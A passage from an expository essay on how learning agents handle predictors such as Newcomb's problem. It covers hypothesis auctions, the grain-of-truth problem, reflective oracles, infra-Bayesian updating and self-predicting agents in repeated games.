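An auction is one way to build such an agent. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its wealth. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice, pays its bid and collects the reward. A hypothesis that overpromises loses wealth and stops winning. But each hypothesis receives a small allowance whose total grows without limit, so even a bankrupt one eventually gets another test if it keeps promising more than the agent expects.

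In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor of actions, the agent gets $1,000,000 every time it tests the hypothesis "take one box and get $1,000,000." It can therefore reject this hypothesis only a limited number of times, after which its own estimate must be at least $1,000,000. Since its estimates can't stay above its rewards, it must earn that much on average, which requires taking one box in almost every round. When it tests the hypothesis "take both boxes and get $1,001,000," it always gets $1,000,000 less than promised. If the predictor is right 90% of the time and its errors are random, a similar result guarantees an average of at least $900,000. The agent would also learn not to buy boxes from a seller who predicts her customers, because refusing never loses money.

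The promises prevent an error that an agent can make if it repeats whichever policy has had the highest average reward. Suppose it chooses a number from a list each round and receives that number as its reward. One policy always takes the highest number, and another often takes a lower one. If the agent mostly tests the first policy on lists with nothing above 0.5 and the second on lists with higher numbers, the worse policy will have the better average. The agent can correct for this by comparing each reward with what the policy promised for that list.

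The result for Newcomb's problem depends on one-boxing paying off whenever the agent does it. But against the 20-round predictor, an agent that tries one-boxing in a single isolated round finds the box empty. If the agent's hypotheses can take its last 20 choices into account, the theory leads to two-boxing. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in the current round whatever those choices were, and a hypothesis that forecasts exactly what the boxes contain will never overestimate the reward. The agent therefore ends up two-boxing in almost every round, for $1,000 each time. Oesterheld and colleagues deliberately consider only the reward in the present round, so their agent has no reason to build a reputation.

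Their theory also doesn't determine what two such agents will do when they play each other. In a Prisoners' Dilemma, they could end up cooperating almost always or almost never. To construct agents that cooperate, Oesterheld and colleagues have each agent test claims that defecting earns a high reward, but only in rounds when the other agent also defects. The claims fail every test, although defecting against a cooperator would have earned a high reward. The theory therefore allows agents to experiment in unrepresentative rounds, which in this case helps both of them.

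These guarantees hold only in the long run, with no limit on how much the agent loses first. The agent also needs slightly more computing power than any of its hypotheses. Otherwise a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend the opposite and promise the maximum reward, and the agent would never test that promise. But the hypotheses don't have to model the predictor. The hypothesis "take one box and get $1,000,000" takes almost no computation, even if the predictor is far more powerful than the agent.

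## Predictors that fit none of the agent's hypotheses

A Bayesian agent divides its belief among a list of hypotheses, and the standard guarantees for Bayesian learning assume that the true hypothesis is on the list. Learning theorists call this assumption realizability, and game theorists call it the grain of truth assumption. It is easy to satisfy when the predictor uses a table of traits or a running count of past choices, but much harder when the predictor contains a model of the agent, because an exact description of that predictor includes the agent and all of the agent's hypotheses.

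The guarantee is strong when it applies. If the agent gives the true hypothesis a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, the probability it assigns to its whole sequence of observations is at least a thousandth of the probability under the true hypothesis. If the true hypothesis also makes each observation certain, the agent can give what happens a probability of 1/2 or less at most nine times, because ten such probabilities would multiply to less than 1 in 1,000. This holds even if the predictor keeps changing its method, as long as the true hypothesis describes the changes. Armstrong's CDT agent gave every forecast a probability of at most 1/2 and lost 1,000 times in a row, so it can't have given the true hypothesis a reasonable prior probability.

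An agent without a grain of truth, meaning one whose hypotheses are all false, can become very confident in one of them. Suppose it considers only two hypotheses, that the predictor is right 60% of the time or 40% of the time, when the predictor is actually tossing a coin. Each correct forecast multiplies the odds in favor of 60% by 1.5, and each wrong one divides them by 1.5. After 1,000 forecasts, the predictor might easily have been right 512 times and wrong 488 times. If the agent started with even odds, its odds are now almost 17,000 to 1 in favor of 60%, although a predictor that is right 60% of the time would be very unlikely to score as low as 512. This happens because Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other, and 40% fits even worse.

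### A list that has to contain its owner

Suppose an agent considers every program that finishes within a million steps, and deliberates by running them all. Its deliberation takes far more than a million steps. A predictor that simulates this deliberation takes at least as long, so it isn't one of the programs the agent considers. Raising the limit doesn't help, because the agent then has more programs to run and its deliberation takes longer too.

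Removing the limit doesn't help either. AIXI, an idealized agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, considers every environment that a program can compute and gives simpler ones more weight. But no program can compute what AIXI will do, so AIXI doesn't consider any environment that contains an exact model of it.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that arises when two agents try to include each other in their lists of hypotheses. If the first agent's best strategy is missing from the second agent's list, the second can add it. This changes the second agent's beliefs, which may change its own best strategy to one missing from the first agent's list. The first agent adds that strategy, its own best strategy changes too, and the second agent's list is out of date again. To end the loop, they need a list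 that already contains the best strategies for agents whose beliefs are based on that list.

Small lists of this kind exist. One example, in the repeated Prisoners' Dilemma, contains all the strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. A player who believes that the other is using one of these does best by cooperating until the other seems likely enough to defect soon, and then defecting for good, which is also a strategy on the list. If we add tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, the list no longer always contains the player's best strategy. A player who might be facing tit for tat could have a reason to go back to cooperating after a defection, which none of the original strategies does.

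### Players who learn about each other

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) is about two players who repeat the same game forever. Each knows its own payoffs, has private beliefs about the other's strategy, and does whatever is best given those beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer showed that if each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give some positive probability to the strategy the other is actually using, both players will eventually predict accurately how the game will continue. Their play will also approach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could gain by changing strategy alone.

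The result covers only what the players actually do. An agent that habitually two-boxes and correctly expects an empty box every time predicts the future course of the game perfectly, but it may still be wrong about what would happen if it habitually one-boxed.

Later results made the grain of truth look hard to obtain. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, summarize work that John Nachbar published in 1997 and 2005. He showed that in games like matching pennies, no list of strategies can meet all of these conditions:

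1. Each player learns to predict the other.
2. The list allows for simple changes, so that if it contains a strategy, it also contains the same strategy with heads and tails swapped.
3. For every strategy that randomizes, the list contains a deterministic one that only makes choices the first would make with at least some minimum probability.
4. Each player always has a strategy on the list that is close to the best reply.

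Matching pennies shows where the conflict comes from. One player wins if the two coins match, and the other wins if they differ. If both players were deterministic and had learned to predict each other, each would choose the side that wins against the predicted choice. They can't both win, so at least one of them must have predicted wrongly.

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, found that players in some very simple games almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately, and almost never come close to a Nash equilibrium. In these games, the players' payoffs vary slightly at random. For example, if matching on heads pays 1.01, matching on tails pays 1, and failing to match pays nothing, a rational player is willing to randomize only if it thinks the chance of heads is exactly 1/2.01, or about 0.4975. When the extra amount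 could be any number in a continuous range, the chance that a player's belief exactly equals the required value is zero. Rational players therefore don't randomize, and an opponent who could predict them would beat them every time.

Both arguments rely on at least one player wanting to avoid being predicted. They apply directly to Death in Damascus but much less to Newcomb's problem, where the agent loses nothing by being predictable. Nachbar's theorem also excludes games in which a player has a dominant action, such as two-boxing in a single round of Newcomb's problem.

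### An oracle that may answer at random

In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) constructed a large list of hypotheses that includes the agents that use it. They used a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano had introduced the year before. A program can ask the oracle whether some program is more than, say, 70% likely to output "one box". The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above 70% and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly 70%, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random.

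The oracle can answer questions about a program that consults the same oracle, because it may answer at random when the probability in question is exactly 50%. Suppose a program asks whether it is more than 50% likely to one-box, and then does the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would never one-box, and if it always answered no, the program would always one-box, so either answer would be false. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program one-boxes exactly half the time, which is when random answers are allowed. An agent that defies its own forecast, as in the diagonal argument, therefore gets a correct forecast of 50%.

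Leike and colleagues' list contains every strategy that a program with access to the oracle can follow, including every strategy an ordinary program can follow. It also includes Bayes-optimal agents (those that always do what is best given their beliefs), even ones whose beliefs range over this same list. Such an agent uses the oracle to find out which of two actions has the higher expected payoff. If the expected payoffs are equal, the oracle's answer may be random.

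This is how rational players can come to randomize in matching pennies, and how the construction avoids the two impossibility results. The construction doesn't meet Nachbar's third condition, because the list contains randomizing strategies that no deterministic strategy on the list can replace. Foster and Young's argument requires payoffs that can vary over a continuous range, and the programs on the list can't represent every number in such a range. The oracle's answers about programs that never finish are also partly unconstrained, which can make two actions exactly equal in value.

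No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle. But Leike and colleagues showed that for at least one such oracle, a program can make a series of guesses that approach the right answers, although it cannot determine how close each guess is. Demski and Garrabrant point out that agents using these oracles need unlimited processing power. All the agents must also share the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for players in the real world, though they speculate that the assumption might suit members of a common culture.

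### When Bayesian agents stop learning

Having the truth on the list isn't always enough. Wyeth and colleagues prove that Bayes-optimal players with this list meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions if they know which repeated game they are playing. They say the 2016 paper had not correctly stated or proved this. In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the present round end up choosing heads and tails at random, about equally often.

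If players don't know what game they are in, or even that there is another player, they can get stuck. Suppose one player wins when the pennies match and repeats heads, heads, tails, while the other always plays heads. The first wins two-thirds of the rounds and the second wins one-third. Either could win every round by adjusting to the other. But if the second player is 90% sure that it will never win again once it plays tails, playing tails seems worth at most 0.1 wins per round, less than the one-third it gets now. So it never plays tails and never gets evidence against this belief. Leike and colleagues show that priors like this can keep both players in such a pattern forever, even though each gives the truth a positive probability.

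A Newcomb agent could have the same kind of prior about one-boxing. It would take both boxes forever and regard every empty box as confirmation that the predictor is accurate.

Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a long stretch before picking again. In the example, each pick has a 10% chance of being a hypothesis on which playing tails is harmless, so the agent soon tries tails and finds out whether it is. Leike and colleagues prove that if every player uses Thompson sampling over their class of environments, then for any small shortfall, the probability that each player is within that shortfall of its best reply approaches 1. The players therefore approach a Nash equilibrium, even if none of them knew the game beforehand.

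This kind of exploration suits an agent that faces a predictor, because the agent tries out whole policies for a while instead of deviating only in isolated rounds. But the agent also tries options that really are ruinous, which a Bayes-optimal agent with a sensible prior might have avoided.

The construction still doesn't lead the agent to one-box. If the predictor in Aaronson's variant uses the oracle to compute the agent's probability of one-boxing, the agent can represent that predictor exactly. But the agent treats the predictor's program as fixed when it works out its best reply, so it takes both boxes if its choice doesn't affect later rounds. Value-based learners also take both boxes when they converge.

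### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, first published in 2020, for agents that can't include the true hypothesis among those they consider. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis assigns a probability to everything the agent might observe, but an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be partial. For example, it can be "if I one-box, the box is full at least 90% of the time", without specifying how the predictor works or what happens if the agent two-boxes. Such a hypothesis can be true of a predictor too complicated for the agent to describe.

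Formally, a partial hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions that satisfy its constraints. The agent doesn't assign probabilities to the distributions in this set, a kind of uncertainty economists call Knightian. It values each policy by its expected payoff under the worst distribution in the set for that policy, and chooses the policy with the highest value. Under the partial hypothesis above, one-boxing is worth at least $900,000, while two-boxing might bring only $1,000, so the agent takes one box.

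An agent that judges policies by their worst case one-boxes only if its hypothesis links the contents of the box to its policy. If the hypothesis is only that the box is full with some unknown probability, whatever the agent's policy, the worst case is $0 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, so the agent takes both boxes. Infra-Bayesianism allows for this link by letting a hypothesis specify a different set of distributions for each policy.

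*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, a 2026 workshop paper by Manish Aryal and colleagues, gives an example of how cautious such an agent is. A machine has two arms, and an unknown process resets their chances of paying out before every pull. The first arm's chance is always between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees at least 0.4 on average. It does so even if the first arm has been paying more, because whatever sets the chances might be luring it. This caution is reasonable against an opponent, but it sacrifices payouts needlessly when nobody controls the machine.

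The agent can also give prior probabilities to several partial hypotheses and update them. It then averages across the hypotheses but still assumes the worst within each one.

### An update that remembers other branches

Worst-case reasoning creates a problem when the agent learns something. Suppose there are two kinds of predictor, and the agent won't assign probabilities to them. The first kind gives the agent $10 outright with probability 0.8. Otherwise, it offers a choice between a sealed box, which is empty, and a sure $4. The second kind gives $10 outright with probability 0.2. Otherwise, it offers the same choice, but the box contains $10. Before anything happens, the agent's plans are worth:

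| | Plan to take the box | Plan to take the $4 |
|---|---|---|
| First kind | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = $8.00 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = $8.80 |
| Second kind | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 10 = $10.00 | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = $5.20 |
| Worst case | $8.00 | $5.20 |

The agent plans to take the box. Suppose it doesn't get the $10 outright and has to choose. If it forgets the possibility that has been ruled out, the box is worth $0 in the worst case and the sure payment is worth $4. The agent would then abandon its plan, even though the plan already allowed for everything it has learned.

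The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by keeping two extra numbers for each distribution. The scale is the probability that the distribution gave to what the agent has observed. The offset is the expected payoff from the branches that the observation ruled out. The agent then values a policy under each distribution as

scale × (expected payoff from here on) + offset

For the first kind of predictor, the scale is 0.2 and the offset is $8. For the second kind, they are 0.8 and $2. The agent therefore gets the same figures as in the table and takes the box as planned. A final step rescales all the values together, which doesn't affect the choice. If each set contains only one distribution, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

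The offset can also depend on the policy. In counterfactual mugging, an infra-Bayesian agent that knew the rules would have an offset after tails of 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000 for the policy of paying the $100, because that policy would have earned it $10,000 after heads, and an offset of $0 for refusing. Paying costs it only 0.5 × $100 = $50, so it pays, unlike an ACDT agent.

### The first implementation

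Aryal and colleagues describe their program as the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian learner. It handles problems with a few possible outcomes and no changing situation. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box may hold $10. The agent chooses a probability p of one-boxing, and a predictor with accuracy a reads p. It forecasts one-boxing with probability

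p × (2a − 1) + (1 − a)

This is the same as drawing the forecast from the agent's own policy with probability 2a − 1 and otherwise tossing a fair coin. The agent gets $10 whenever the forecast is one-boxing and $1 more whenever it two-boxes, so its expected payoff is

10 × [p × (2a − 1) + (1 − a)] + (1 − p)

Collecting the terms that contain p gives

11 − 10a + p × [10 × (2a − 1) − 1]

The payoff rises with p when 10 × (2a − 1) > 1, or a > 0.55. The agent should always one-box if the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55 and always two-box if it is below. At exactly 0.55, every policy is worth $5.50. This threshold is the same as EDT's general cutoff, 1/2 + K/(2M), with K = 1 and M = 10.

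In the simulations, the agent consistently chose the best policy. But Aryal and colleagues had given it the payoffs, the accuracy and the formula that links the forecast to p, so it learned nothing about the predictor. It also had no uncertainty about the environment, so there was no worst case to consider. An ordinary program that compared the expected payoffs of whole policies would have made the same choices. Aryal and colleagues write that the agent chose correctly "for the correct reason", but they had supplied that reason in the formula.

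The same formula shows how hard it might be for such an agent to learn the accuracy, a. Suppose it knows only that a is between 0.5 and 0.9, treats this as Knightian uncertainty, and judges each policy by its worst case. Always one-boxing then guarantees only $5, which is what it pays when a is 0.5. Always two-boxing guarantees only $2, which is what it pays when a is 0.9. The best policy is to one-box half the time, which pays $5.50 whatever a is. But at p = 0.5, the box is also full half the time whatever a is, so the agent could play forever without learning anything about a, even if a is 0.9 and always one-boxing would pay $9.

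An agent that already knew that a was above 0.55 would always one-box. To find that out, the agent would need to try other values of p, or assign prior probabilities to different accuracies, as a Bayesian would.

A separate experiment does involve learning. A machine has two arms, and the agent doesn't know which is better. One pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other pays 1 with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the better arm also has a small chance of a catastrophe, a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent learned about the arms in the usual way but treated whether the world was risky as Knightian uncertainty. When 99% of worlds were risky, it had a catastrophe in 4% of runs, the same as a Bayesian agent that knew the 99% figure. A Bayesian agent that thought only 1% of worlds were risky had one in 65% of runs.

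When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the right prior. So its caution helps mainly when the alternative is a badly wrong prior. For an agent that faces a predictor, the equivalent mistake might be giving almost no prior weight to the possibility of being predicted.

### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues go back to complete hypotheses, but include the agent in them. Each hypothesis, which they call a universe, gives probabilities for what the agent will observe and what it will do. The agent updates on both, so its own actions can be evidence about which universe it is in, and therefore about other agents.

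Suppose the agent considers two universes, equally likely at first. In one, it one-boxes with probability 0.9 and the box is full with probability 0.9. In the other, both probabilities are 0.1. Within each universe, the choice and the box are independent. But one-boxing is evidence for the first universe, so the probability of a full box is

given one-boxing: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

given two-boxing: 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

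The agent expects $820,000 from one-boxing and $181,000 from two-boxing, so it takes one box. An agent that models itself and its environment separately would assign a probability of 0.5 to the box being full whichever choice it made, so it would take both.

This doesn't last. If the agent one-boxes three times and finds the million each time, it becomes almost certain that it is in the first universe. Its choice then gives it practically no more evidence about what the box contains, so it takes both boxes. Neither universe contains an agent that one-boxes three times and then stops because it has worked out which universe it is in. The agent's own behavior therefore fits none of its hypotheses, which is the grain-of-truth problem again.

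Meulemans and colleagues offer two solutions. The first extends reflective oracles to agents of this kind. The second is a new device, the reflective universal inductor, which they prove exists and which makes predictions about programs that may themselves use its predictions. In both solutions, the list of universes includes every computable one, and the agents can form consistent predictions of each other.

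They also chose EDT as the way their agent evaluates its options. One reason is that EDT lets agents cooperate in some cases where CDT doesn't. Another is that today's large AI models also predict actions and observations together, by estimating conditional probabilities. Neither reason shows that EDT is the right theory for an agent facing a predictor. They set FDT aside because it is hard to formalize in their framework. Their agent must give every action a positive probability, which avoids the division by zero that affects an EDT agent in the five-and-ten problem.

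Given a grain of truth, these agents approach what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with other agents' choices. Two identical agents can cooperate in a Prisoners' Dilemma under this equilibrium because each expects the other to make the same choice it does. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, each player takes the others' strategies as fixed.

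If the two have always cooperated, neither has seen what happens when it defects. Meulemans and colleagues say this expectation then comes from the agent's prior, which gives more weight to simpler universes. A universe with two similar agents is simpler to describe than one with two different agents. Each extra bit of description halves the weight, so if a universe in which only this agent defects takes ten more bits to describe than one in which both do, the agent thinks its copy is 1,024 times as likely to defect too as to cooperate.

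This is a good reason to expect correlation before there is any evidence, but the agent may never test it. Suppose instead that the agent and its copy both choose at random, with the same probabilities but independent random numbers. Over time, the agent will see that its copy cooperates equally often whether the agent cooperates or defects. Once the agent learns this, its choice is no longer evidence about its copy's choice, and it defects unless cooperating benefits it in later rounds. The belief that supports cooperation is therefore most likely to last if the agent never defects and so never tests it.
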